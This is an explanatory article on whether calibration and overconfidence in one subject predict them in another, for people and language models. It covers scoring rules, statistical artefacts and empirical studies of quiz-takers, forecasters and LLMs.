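# Does calibration in one domain predict calibration in another, for humans and models?

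## What is calibration, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

Calibration is how closely the probabilities someone states match how often the events happen. A weather forecaster is calibrated if rain falls on about 80% of the days she gave an 80% chance. Likewise, a quiz player or language model that reports 80% confidence in each of a thousand answers is calibrated if about 800 are right. Researchers have measured calibration in weather forecasting, laboratory psychology, geopolitical forecasting tournaments, panels of experts and, more recently, language models.

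Any such record comes from a particular set of questions. People who rely on forecasts usually also want to know whether a good record in one subject is a reason to believe the same person or model in another, where no record exists yet.

Checking calibration is a matter of sorting and counting. Here is an invented record of 200 yes-or-no forecasts, grouped by stated probability.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
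|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| 70% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The forecasts of 10% and 40% are calibrated. The forecasts of 70% and 90% are 10 points too high, which is overconfidence. Below 50%, overconfident forecasts are too low, so someone who gives a 10% chance to things that happen a quarter of the time is too sure that they won't happen. A reliability diagram plots the last column against the first, and a calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal.

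### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

A forecaster can be calibrated and still be of very little use. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 70% of them right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user identify which answers are wrong. It lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high confidence is on average. Psychologists often call this resolution or metacognitive sensitivity.

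Foster and Hart (2022) make the same point in *Calibeating* with the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. Another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the second has only stated the base rate, the overall frequency of rain. Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee long-run calibration whatever the weather, with a procedure that uses no meteorology. So a calibrated record in geopolitics does not even prove that the forecaster knows about geopolitics.

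The opposite failure is to rank answers perfectly by confidence but state the wrong confidence levels. In *How to measure metacognition*, Fleming and Lau (2014) imagine a quiz-taker who gives 90% to every answer she gets right and 80% to every answer she gets wrong, and who is right 60% of the time. Anyone who knew this could avoid mistakes by accepting only her 90% answers. Yet her confidence averages 86%, 26 points above her accuracy.

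Her problem is easier to fix. If we relabel her 90% forecasts as 100% and her 80% forecasts as 0%, they become perfect, whereas no relabelling helps the man who says 50% every day. The forecast-verification specialists Zhu and Ebert write that statistical methods can in principle always correct reliability (their word for calibration) but cannot improve resolution in that way. Working out the right relabelling requires known outcomes, so in a subject where no outcomes are known yet, the only relabelling available is one learned from another subject.

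### How to score it

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between each forecast $p_i$ and its outcome $y_i$, coded 1 if the event happened (or the answer was right) and 0 if not:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, "no" as well as "yes", which doubles the score for a yes-or-no question.

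Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts. The derivation is short, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out step by step. Take all the forecasts with the same stated probability $p_k$. Let $w_k$ be their share of the total and $q_k$ the fraction of them that came true. Their average squared error is

$$q_k(1-p_k)^2+(1-q_k)p_k^2=(p_k-q_k)^2+q_k(1-q_k).$$

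The first piece on the right is miscalibration. The second is the variance that remains among outcomes inside the group. On average across the groups, that remaining variance equals the variance of all the outcomes, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$ with $\bar y$ the base rate, minus the variance between groups. Hence

$$\text{Brier}=\text{calibration}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}$$

Here uncertainty is the variance of all the outcomes, $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. Calibration is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and its observed frequency, $\sum_k w_k(p_k-q_k)^2$, and lower is better. Resolution is the variance of the observed frequencies between groups, $\sum_k w_k(q_k-\bar y)^2$, and higher is better.

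Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains the terms more plainly as differences between scores. The calibration term is how much a forecaster's score would improve if each stated probability were replaced by how often the event happened when that probability was given. Resolution is how much better those replacement forecasts score than always forecasting the base rate. Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the base rate. For the 200 forecasts in the table, calibration is 0.0055, resolution is 0.06 and uncertainty is 0.25, and the Brier score is 0.1955.

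Fleming and Lau's quiz-taker scores 0.262. A rival who said 60% for every answer would get a better score, 0.24, without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones at all. By the formula, resolution depends only on how the quiz-taker groups her answers, and hers is already at the maximum. Spreading her ratings more widely would therefore not raise it, contrary to what Fleming and Lau remark.

Work on language models more often reports expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence:

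$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The table's ECE is 0.055. ECE is easy to read, but it depends on how the answers are binned. The quiz-taker's ECE is 0.38 with a separate bin for each rating and 0.26 with one wide bin for both. Binning also matters for real models. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that the ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because most of the model's confidence ratings were at a few values such as 90, 95 and 100. ECE also ignores the direction of the error, so confidence 10 points too high counts the same as confidence 10 points too low. Subtracting accuracy from mean confidence gives the direction.

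Neither number isolates discrimination. For that, researchers use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random correct answer carries higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr\bigl(\text{confidence when right}>\text{confidence when wrong}\bigr)$$

When AUROC is applied to event forecasts, "happened" and "did not happen" replace right and wrong. The base-rate forecaster scores 0.5, meaning that confidence is uninformative. The quiz-taker scores 1, and the data in the table give 0.77. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that adding the same amount to every confidence does not change AUROC.

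AUROC varies with skill at the task itself. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, gave language models three two-choice tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, AUROC rose and fell with performance across the tasks, while a measure that corrects for performance did not differ significantly between tasks. A lower AUROC in a new subject may therefore mean only that the model knows less about it.

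### One forecaster, two subjects

Suppose a forecaster says 80% about 50 geopolitical events, of which 40 happen, and 80% about 50 AI events, of which 30 happen.

| | Geopolitics | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequency | 80% | 60% |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.04 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Of the 0.12 rise in the Brier score, 0.04 is miscalibration from overconfidence about AI, and 0.08 comes from less predictable outcomes. Events that happen 60% of the time are harder to predict than events that happen 80% of the time, even for someone who knows the base rate exactly. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, accordingly treat this second component, uncertainty, as a property of the forecasting environment. But a forecaster who knew more about AI could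 have recovered part of the 0.08 as resolution by saying 90% for some of the events and 30% for others.

Pooling the two subjects would hide most of this. Across all 100 forecasts, 70 events happened, so the forecaster looks 10 points overconfident, which is true of neither subject. If 45 of the geopolitical events and 35 of the AI events had happened, the pooled record would look perfect even though the forecasts for each subject were off by 10 points in opposite directions. With only 50 events per subject, luck alone can also move a frequency by several points.

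Mixing topics makes it harder to interpret the split of the Brier score into calibration and resolution, as Merkle and Hartman explain. Unlike the base rate of rainy days, the base rate of "yes" across questions about coups, share prices and epidemics depends on arbitrary choices of wording. Reversing half the questions, so that "will the government fall?" becomes "will it survive?", leaves each Brier score the same but can change the calibration and resolution terms.

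### Three forms of overconfidence

Overconfidence is more confidence than one's accuracy warrants. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) found that researchers had used the word for three different things. The first is overestimation, as when a student believes he got five quiz questions right but got three. The second is overplacement, as when he thinks he came top but half the class beat him. The third is overprecision, which is too much certainty that one's beliefs are correct. Psychologists usually test for overprecision by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the true value less than half the time.

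The different forms of overconfidence do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own scores but underestimate how they compare with others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about everyone else's, so their guesses are pulled towards what they expected beforehand, more so for others than for themselves. Suppose a student expects scores of 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everybody gets 2. She might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, overestimating her score and underestimating her standing.

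A finding that overconfidence does or does not persist across subjects is hard to interpret without knowing which form of overconfidence the researchers measured. Often they measured a mixture. When people pick one of two answers and state the probability that they are right, being too sure of the answers and overestimating their score are the same error, so the data cannot separate them. The standard measures for language models also start from confidence in single answers, so they have the same problem.

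### Three kinds of carry-over

Level carry-over means that a person or model is miscalibrated in the same direction and by the same amount in two domains. If it holds, and a forecaster's probabilities are 20 points too high on elections, a reader can subtract 20 points from her AI forecasts. Rank carry-over means that the people or models that are better calibrated than others in one domain are also better calibrated than others in the second, which is enough for someone choosing between two experts. Correction transfer means that an adjustment or training fitted in one domain improves calibration in another. A hospital relies on correction transfer if it scales down a chatbot's confidence after testing it on cardiology, then uses the same scaling for neurology.

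Any one of these can hold without the other two. The table below gives each forecaster's mean confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, for a first subject and then a second. The correction subtracts the first subject's figure from the forecasts in the second.

| Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Level | Rank | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10, then +11 | +11, then +10 | holds | fails | fails |
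| +5, then −10 | +10, then −20 | fails | holds | fails |
| +10, then +30 | +20, then +12 | fails | fails | holds |

If only the ranking carries over, A is better calibrated than B in both domains, but both forecasters go from overconfident in the first to underconfident in the second, so lowering their forecasts makes them less accurate. If only the correction carries over, A is better calibrated in the first domain and B in the second, and the size of each forecaster's error changes. Subtracting each forecaster's old error still helps in the second domain, where A goes from 30 points too high to 20 and B goes from 12 too high to 8 too low.

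The row where only level holds needs more explanation. A and B are so alike that a one-point wobble reverses their order. The correction fails because an average conceals where the errors sit. Suppose that half of A's forecasts are at 90% and half at 60%. In the first subject the 90s come true 70% of the time and the 60s are sound. In the second the 90s are sound and the 60s come true only 38% of the time. Cutting the 90s to 70% brings A's average confidence within a point of accuracy and leaves every single forecast at least 20 points out; ECE goes from 0.11 to 0.21. (B's errors follow the same pattern.)

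A correlation between people's overconfidence in two subjects measures only rank, meaning whether the people who are more overconfident in one subject also tend to be more overconfident in the other. If everyone's overconfidence in the second subject rose by 15 points, the correlation would stay the same, even though nobody's level of overconfidence would have carried over.

Discrimination might carry over, or fail to, independently of calibration. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) note in *Metacognition in LLMs* that psychologists have long disputed whether people judge their own thinking with one general ability or several specific ones, and raise the same question about language models.

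### What counts as a different domain

A domain is a subject area, such as geopolitics, medicine or AI progress, though the boundaries between domains are rough. Merkle and Hartman's data come from ACE, a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency and usually described as geopolitical. Its questions covered elections, regime change, violence by non-state groups, the Eurozone crisis, financial markets and infectious disease. Someone who stayed calibrated across these questions was arguably already calibrated in several domains.

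When the subject changes, other things often change too, including the format of the task. Choosing whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone and saying how sure you are is a different task from giving a range that you are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. The tasks would differ even if both questions were about rivers. With language models, format includes how researchers obtain the confidence. They can compute it from the probabilities the model assigns to pieces of text, or ask the model to state a number. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that a model can be well calibrated by one method and badly calibrated by the other, so researchers who used the first for medicine and the second for law could mistake a difference in method for a difference between subjects.

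Time horizon is the other common confound in comparisons between domains. Some ACE questions opened and closed within a week, while others ran for months. A question about what AI will be able to do in 2035 differs from one about next month's election in both subject and horizon, so a forecaster who does well on the election and badly on AI may just be bad at long horizons. A fairer test of whether subject matters would compare the election with an AI benchmark result due the same month, with both as yes-or-no questions.

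## Why can comparisons between subjects mislead?

A forecaster who is equally well calibrated in two subjects can have very different records in them, even if the questions share a format and a time horizon. Some of the difference may come from luck, from harder questions in one subject, or from the way researchers calculate overconfidence.

### Luck in small records

Suppose a calibrated forecaster says 80% about 50 unrelated events. The share that happen has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/50}$, or 5.7 points, so in about 19 out of 20 such records it falls within 11 points of 80%, between 69% and 91%. The corresponding margin for the difference between two such records is about 16 points, because chance affects both.

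The forecaster in the earlier example said 80% about 50 AI events and saw 30 happen. A calibrated forecaster would see 30 or fewer about once in a thousand such records, so luck is a poor explanation. If 35 had happened, luck would be hard to rule out, since a calibrated forecaster would see 35 or fewer about 6% of the time.

Measures that ignore the direction of errors, such as ECE, also bias comparisons between subjects, because chance errors in opposite directions don't cancel. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster makes 500 forecasts at 80%, the share that come true will differ from 80% by 1.4 points on average. With 50 forecasts the average difference is 4.5 points, and with 10 it is nearly 10. The subject with fewer questions therefore tends to look worse calibrated.

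Rankings are noisy too. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments of 100 yes-or-no questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%. Each simulated contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, up or down at random. A contestant who missed by 10 percentage points lost to one who missed by 15 about a quarter of the time. Even when the gap was 10 points, the better forecaster lost about one tournament in ten.

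When Aldous ran a large tournament with 300 contestants, whose forecasts missed the true probabilities by amounts spread evenly from 0 to 30 points, the winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the most accurate contestant never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score. Among the many who were slightly worse, a few scored better because they happened to err towards what occurred. For example, if the true probability is 50% on each of 100 questions, a perfect forecaster's squared errors add up to 25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random averages 26, which is worse, but still beats the perfect forecaster about 15% of the time. With hundreds of such people in the tournament, at least one will beat her.

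The paradox depends on some contestants being near-perfect forecasters. When Aldous made everyone less accurate, better forecasters became more likely to win, though less so than one might guess. He also points out that real contestants read the same evidence and tend to err in the same direction, whereas the contestants in his model erred independently. Still, if we pick the winner of a geopolitical tournament and test her on medicine, we should expect her to rank lower, even if her skill carries over completely.

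### Correlations between unreliable measures

Luck also shrinks correlations. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between two separate measurements of the same people in the same subject. Suppose forecasters' true overconfidence varies with a standard deviation of 5.7 points, the same size as the standard error from 50 forecasts at 80%. Half of the variance between their records is then luck, and the reliability is 0.5. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities in two subjects,

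$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

Dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_1R_2}$ is called correcting for attenuation. If both reliabilities are 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.15 implies a true correlation of 0.30. With 200 forecasts per subject, the reliabilities would be 0.8, and the same true correlation would produce an observed correlation of 0.24.

The objection to using the corrected correlation of 0.30 is that it assumes unlimited questions, and nobody has a record that long. Suppose a forecaster's record shows 10 points more overconfidence than average in one subject, and that overconfidence varies equally among forecasters in both subjects. With the observed correlation of 0.15, the best guess for the second subject is 1.5 points above average. Using 0.30 would double that to 3 points, as if luck had not affected her record.

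So the corrected figure is the right one for asking whether overconfidence is a general trait, and the raw figure for deciding how far to trust a particular record. Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) address the first question in *Individual differences in overconfidence*. They acknowledge that single measures of overconfidence correlate only modestly, but find a reliable common core when they analyse the measures with methods from research on individual differences.

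Correction magnifies sampling error as well. In a sample of 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.15 has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.34, which becomes −0.10 to 0.67 if the correction doubles it. The type of reliability used affects the result even more. Researchers can estimate reliability by correlating two halves of a single session or by testing people again later. Rahnev (2025) found that measures of metacognition, people's insight into their own performance, had very high split-half reliability but mostly poor reliability on retesting. A reliability of 0.9 in both subjects would raise the correlation from 0.15 to 0.17, while a reliability of 0.3 would raise it to 0.50.

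### Harder questions

In psychology, the hard-easy effect is the shift from underconfidence on easy questions to overconfidence on hard ones. Suppose a student's confidence changes only half as much as her accuracy. On a medical exam she gets 85% right and is 80% confident. On a law exam she gets 65% right and is 70% confident. She looks underconfident about medicine and overconfident about law, but the difference comes only from the difficulty of the exams.

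Language models show the effect within a single subject. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) told eleven models from 2024 and 2025 a person's sex and current age. The models guessed the age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers computed the true probabilities from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On easier versions, the models tended to be underconfident.

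The models differed greatly in how much they adjusted their confidence for difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's overconfidence hardly changed with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 80% confidence and barely lowered it on harder questions, so its overconfidence rose almost one point for every point of difficulty. A model like that would look well calibrated in any subject where it got 80% right.

For people, part of the hard-easy effect is an artefact. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, examined quizzes where people choose between two answers and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. Someone who gets everything right on such a quiz can't be overconfident, and someone who gets half right can't be underconfident. Random error in reporting confidence is therefore enough to produce a hard-easy effect. Juslin and colleagues estimated that it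 would create 6 points of overconfidence at 50% correct and 6 points of underconfidence at 100%.

Luck in the scores adds to this, because accuracy is also part of the overconfidence score. Juslin and colleagues imagine four people who are all 75% confident and would all get 75% right in the long run. On one quiz they happen to score 80, 70, 80 and 70. The two low scorers now look 5 points overconfident and the two high scorers 5 points underconfident, a perfect hard-easy effect among four perfectly calibrated people. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, generalised the point. Write $f$ for average confidence on a test and $d$ for the proportion correct. Across tests,

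$$\text{cov}(d,\,f-d)=\text{cov}(d,f)-\text{var}(d),$$

which is negative whenever confidence varies less than accuracy. Merkle concludes that almost any judge in almost any realistic experiment will show the effect, so finding it tells us nothing about the judge.

In 17 sets of quiz data from their own laboratory, Juslin and colleagues found that overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for each 10-point fall in accuracy. After they corrected for both artefacts, the rise was 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. They did not correct for a third cause, regression to the mean, and they acknowledge that some of this regression is a real and repeatable pattern. If confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, it will be too high on hard subjects every time. The artefact from lucky scores can't explain the life-table results, because the accuracy in those results was exact.

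The way researchers choose questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 sets of quiz results where the experimenters had selected the questions with 35 where they had drawn them at random from a defined population, such as all German cities above a certain size. Average confidence was 73% in both, but accuracy was 64% on the selected questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence was 9 points and 1 point respectively. When Juslin and colleagues matched hard sets at 65% correct, selected questions still gave 10 points of overconfidence and random ones 5. This is evidence against the psychologists Griffin and Tversky's argument that random questions produce little overconfidence only because they are easier. Someone tested on hand-picked history trivia and randomly drawn geography questions could therefore look overconfident only about history.

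### Subtracting accuracy from confidence

Overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, so a correlation between overconfidence in two subjects mixes several relationships. With $C$ for a person's confidence and $A$ for accuracy,

$$\text{cov}(C_1-A_1,\;C_2-A_2)=\text{cov}(C_1,C_2)+\text{cov}(A_1,A_2)-\text{cov}(C_1,A_2)-\text{cov}(A_1,C_2).$$

The term $\text{cov}(A_1,A_2)$ measures shared ability. Suppose everyone reports 75% confidence in both subjects, and people's accuracy in one correlates at 0.5 with their accuracy in the other. Their overconfidence will also correlate at 0.5, even though everyone is equally confident. Shared ability can also hide a stable difference in confidence. If half the group is 10 points more confident than the rest in both subjects, and also 10 points more accurate, subtracting accuracy from confidence makes everyone equally overconfident and the correlation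 disappears.

An alternative measure, which Parker and Stone (2010) call unjustified confidence in *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence*, compares people's confidence with that of others who are equally accurate. They show that this measure and overconfidence can lead to different conclusions. In the example where everyone says 75%, people differ in overconfidence only because they differ in ability, and they don't differ in unjustified confidence.

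A related dispute concerns the Dunning-Kruger effect, the popular finding that the least able people overestimate themselves most. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* describes a study that attributes the pattern to flawed statistics. When the researchers corrected the statistics, they found that the most able people tended to be the most overconfident.

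Another approach uses a task where skill gives people almost no guidance. Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, briefly showed people blurred images, asked whether each showed, say, a chimpanzee or a baseball player, and then asked how well they had done. Estimated and actual scores correlated at −0.17 in one study and −0.02 in another, compared with 0.35 on a reasoning test and 0.57 on a numeracy test. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* describes an adversarial collaboration, in which two research teams that disagreed settled on the tests in advance. The teams gave several tasks of this kind to 942 people and found robust relationships between tasks. Such tasks remove ability from the comparison, but they also remove knowledge. A forecaster's confidence normally rests on some knowledge, so people who are too sure about blurred images may not be too sure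 about elections.

Subtraction also makes the measure noisier. *Large-scale experimental investigation of the reliability of confidence measures* (Bouleau, Lebreton and Jacquemet, 2025) resampled data from 103 studies and 6,000 participants. Estimates of a person's confidence stopped becoming much more reliable after about 50 trials, and they were more stable than estimates of accuracy. The Psychonomic Society's *How attentional control got too much attention* reports a general problem in attention research, where subtracting one average from another often cancels real differences between people and amplifies noise when the two are highly correlated. If two measures have equal variance, reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and a correlation of 0.5, the reliability of their difference is only 0.5.

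Measures of discrimination also depend on ability. Vuorre and Metcalfe (2021), in *Measures of relative metacognitive accuracy are confounded with task performance*, attribute this to guessing. Suppose two people take a 100-question test with four options per question. Both report 100% confidence when they know the answer and 25% when they guess, so both have perfect insight. One knows 80 answers and the other knows 20. The first gets an AUROC of 0.97 and the second only 0.75, because half of the second person's correct answers are lucky guesses made with 25% confidence.

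### Questions that share an outcome

So far the questions have been unrelated, but questions about one subject often depend on the same events. If $n$ errors have equal variance and each pair correlates at $\rho$, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent errors. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry the information of 1.9. Adding more hardly helps, since even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. At a stated 80%, the standard error for 20 questions is 9 points if they are independent and 29 if they correlate at 0.5.

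A well-calibrated forecaster can look miscalibrated in a subject where the outcomes are correlated. Suppose she gives each of 20 events an 80% chance. In eight years out of nine, each event has a 90% chance of happening, and in the ninth a surprise stops them all. Her 80% is the correct overall chance, and her errors on any two events correlate at 0.5. Yet in a normal year about 18 of the events happen and she looks 10 points underconfident, while in the surprise year none happen and she looks 80 points overconfident. Questions about AI benchmarks may well be correlated in this way, because one strong new model can settle many of them at once.

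Rankings can also reward gambling when many questions depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of predicting in 2023 what would happen in US politics in 2025, when the presidential election looked like a coin toss. A forecaster who picks a winner and bases every other prediction on that guess will score very well half the time, so she is much more likely to top the rankings than a calibrated rival.

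*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that scores language models on future events, treats questions as independent in its significance tests. The paper acknowledges that correlation within a topic could make the tests overstate the evidence that one model is better than another, but cites the variety of topics as some reassurance. That variety helps with the overall score but much less with comparisons between subjects, because splitting the results by topic groups together the questions most likely to be correlated.

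### What a sound test would need

A sound test would start with the same people or models answering questions in both subjects. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) compares the same forecasters on two types of event question, because those who choose one type may differ from those who choose the other. It includes only forecasters with at least 40 events and 80 predictions of each type, and combines each forecaster's difference between the two types in a meta-analysis.

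Forty events per subject are too few to judge one person. At a stated 80%, the gap between two subjects would have a margin of nearly 18 points, and a 10-point gap reaches two standard errors only with about 128 independent questions per subject. Averaging over many forecasters reduces the effect of individual quirks, but if everyone answered the same questions, it doesn't reduce the effect of luck in the events. The test therefore needs many unrelated events in each subject. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (2023) suggests giving each block of related questions equal weight, so that twenty versions of one question don't count twenty times.

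The questions should also share a format and horizon, be randomly sampled from a defined population, and cover a similar range of difficulty. Researchers should report confidence and accuracy separately so readers can see which changed.

Finally, the test should measure each subject twice. Suppose people's overconfidence in geopolitics correlates at 0.45 with their overconfidence in medicine. If two measurements of the same people correlate at only 0.5 within each subject, nearly all of the stable difference between people carries over from one subject to the other. If they correlate at 0.9, only about half does.

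## Are people who are overconfident in one subject overconfident in others?

Jurors tend to trust confident witnesses, although confidence is a weak guide to whether a witness is right. If overconfidence carried over between subjects, a court could give a witness a general-knowledge quiz, measure how far her confidence exceeded her score, and discount her testimony by that much. *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It* (Bornstein and Zickafoose, 1999) tested this idea on psychology students. Two visitors spoke to a class for about 25 minutes and gave out a quiz of 46 four-option questions, such as which animal ambergris comes from. The students rated their confidence in each answer from 25% to 100%. Two to seven days later, they answered 46 questions in the same format about the visitors, including the colour of the speaker's shirt.

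The 117 students who finished both parts were about equally overconfident in the two subjects on average, by 16 points on the quiz and 19 points about the visitors, even though they got 31% of the quiz right and 55% of the questions about the visitors. Individual students were less consistent, with a correlation of 0.34 between their overconfidence in the two subjects. In a second experiment, where 96 students watched a film clip instead, the correlation was 0.17. The samples are small enough that this difference could be chance, and pooling the two correlations gives about 0.27. On that estimate, a student who was 10 points more overconfident than her classmates on the quiz would be only about 3 points more overconfident than them about what she had witnessed.

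Students who were more confident in one subject tended to be more confident in the other, but their accuracy carried over less. Average confidence in the two subjects correlated at 0.33 in the first experiment and 0.49 in the second, while accuracy correlated at 0.09 and 0.16.

Other early studies found anything from almost no relationship to a fairly strong one. In 1997, West and Stanovich found correlations of only 0.07 to 0.24 when they compared a general-knowledge test with people's predictions of how well they would slide pennies into a target zone. In 1999, Klayman and colleagues reported correlations near 0.5, using quizzes on topics such as life expectancy in different countries. Two quizzes are more alike than a quiz and a game of skill, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because Bornstein and Zickafoose used the same format for both subjects and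 still found weak correlations.

People can keep roughly the same rank in overconfidence from one subject to another while their average overconfidence changes a lot. Klayman and colleagues found that the same people's overconfidence varied across topics such as famous mountains and tourist cities. *Stability and variability in the realism of confidence judgments over time* (Jonsson and Allwood, 2003) tested 79 Swedish school students on vocabulary and on logical and spatial reasoning, using tests from the national university entrance exam. The students took different versions of both tests three times, two weeks apart. On average across the three occasions, they were 2 points underconfident about vocabulary and 12 points overconfident about reasoning.

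Harder questions can't explain much of that gap. The students got 49% of the vocabulary questions right and 44% of the reasoning questions, so even if their confidence had ignored difficulty, the gap would have been only about 4 points. Instead, they were more confident on the reasoning test (56%) than on the vocabulary test (47%). Jonsson and Allwood had predicted this. They argued that solving a puzzle in several steps brings a lot of information to mind, and that people who feel they have plenty of relevant information become more confident whether or not the information is correct. Using the vocabulary results to correct the students' confidence in their reasoning would have raised it slightly and increased their overconfidence.

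By the early 2000s, there was good evidence that confidence carries over from one kind of test to another. Among 520 people who took a large battery of cognitive tests, those who were confident on one test tended to be confident on the others. The same was true of 107 people who took both cognitive and perceptual tests. It is harder to tell whether overconfidence also carries over, because it depends on people's accuracy as well as their confidence.

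### Baseball, puzzles and body weight

In July 2023, researchers tested this on 381 American baseball fans. They chose baseball because people in a preliminary survey thought consistently overconfident people were most likely to be found in sports prediction. Each fan predicted the winners of ten Major League games, solved ten Raven's matrices (visual puzzles that involve choosing which of eight pieces completes a pattern) and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A weight guess counted as correct if it was within 10 pounds.

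After each task, the fans estimated their own score and everyone's average score. They also set eleven sliders to estimate the percentage of participants with each score from 0 to 10. The researchers calculated overestimation and overplacement by comparing the estimates with the real scores. For overprecision, they subtracted the variance of each fan's slider distribution from the variance of the real scores, so a distribution that was too narrow counted as overprecise.

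Ten months later, 138 of the fans repeated the three tasks and also did the blurred-image test described earlier. In a separate study, 135 football fans predicted ten games on each of two consecutive weekends. The table gives the average correlations.

| | Between different tasks, first session | Between different tasks, ten months later | Between football forecasts a week apart |
|---|---|---|---|
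| Overestimation | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Overplacement | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Overprecision | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

The correlations behind the averages for overestimation and overplacement vary between pairs of tasks. In the first session, fans who overestimated their baseball scores also tended to overestimate their scores on the puzzles (0.22) and on weight guessing (0.15), but overestimation on the puzzles was unrelated to overestimation on weight guessing (−0.01).

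The level of overconfidence carried over even less. On average, the fans thought they had guessed 5.4 of the ten weights correctly, but they had guessed only 1.9. On the puzzles, which they did within a few minutes of guessing the weights, they slightly underestimated themselves, with an average estimate of 4.2 and an average score of 4.4.

The correlation of 0.12 probably understates how much overestimation carries over. The fans did no better than chance at baseball, getting 5.0 games right out of ten, and their estimates of their scores barely correlated with their real scores in either baseball or weight guessing. Subtracting the real scores from the estimates therefore mostly added luck. If the real scores on those two tasks were pure luck, removing it would raise the correlation between overestimation on one and overestimation on the other from 0.15 to about 0.24, which would still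 leave most of the differences between people unexplained.

### Is overprecision the exception?

The correlation of 0.68 looks like strong evidence that people who are too certain in one subject are too certain in others. Earlier data point the same way. Over a set of trivia quizzes, Moore and Healy found a reliability of 0.95 for overprecision, compared with 0.21 for overestimation and 0.29 for overplacement. (This kind of reliability, called Cronbach's alpha, measures how consistently people's results on the separate quizzes line up, and it rises with the number of quizzes.)

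But the baseball study's measure of overprecision contains no information about a fan's own accuracy. The sliders asked about the spread of other people's scores, and the study subtracted each fan's answer from the same real variance, which cannot change how the answers correlate. The 0.68 is therefore a correlation between the widths of three distributions that each person drew. It isn't comparable to the 0.12 for overestimation, which also reflects the luck in two sets of scores.

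People also did not adjust the widths of their distributions much to the task. The real variance of the scores was 2.4 in baseball, 4.6 on the puzzles and 2.4 in weight guessing, while the variances fans drew averaged 5.6, 5.2 and 5.4. Most people's distributions were too wide, so the typical fan was underprecise on all three tasks. Many fans seem to have set the sliders the same way each time out of habit.

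The last column of the table supports this. If the sliders measured a stable trait, forecasts of the same sport a week apart should agree at least as well as answers about baseball, puzzles and body weight in a single sitting. They agreed less, at 0.49 compared with 0.68. The comparison isn't exact because the football fans and baseball fans were different people, but the baseball fans' overprecision on the same task ten months apart also correlated at only 0.4 to 0.5. Part of the 0.68 probably came from how people happened to use the sliders that day.

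Two further studies tested the response format directly. In one, 242 people did the blurred-image task and estimated their scores. They then reported how sure they were of that estimate on a seven-point scale, with a bet of up to a dollar, with a 90% interval and with sliders. The four answers concerned the same belief but correlated at only 0.11 on average. In a simulation of rational people whose answers contained random error, the answers correlated at 0.46. Twenty-seven people at a social science conference, mostly academics, had also predicted higher correlations than the study found.

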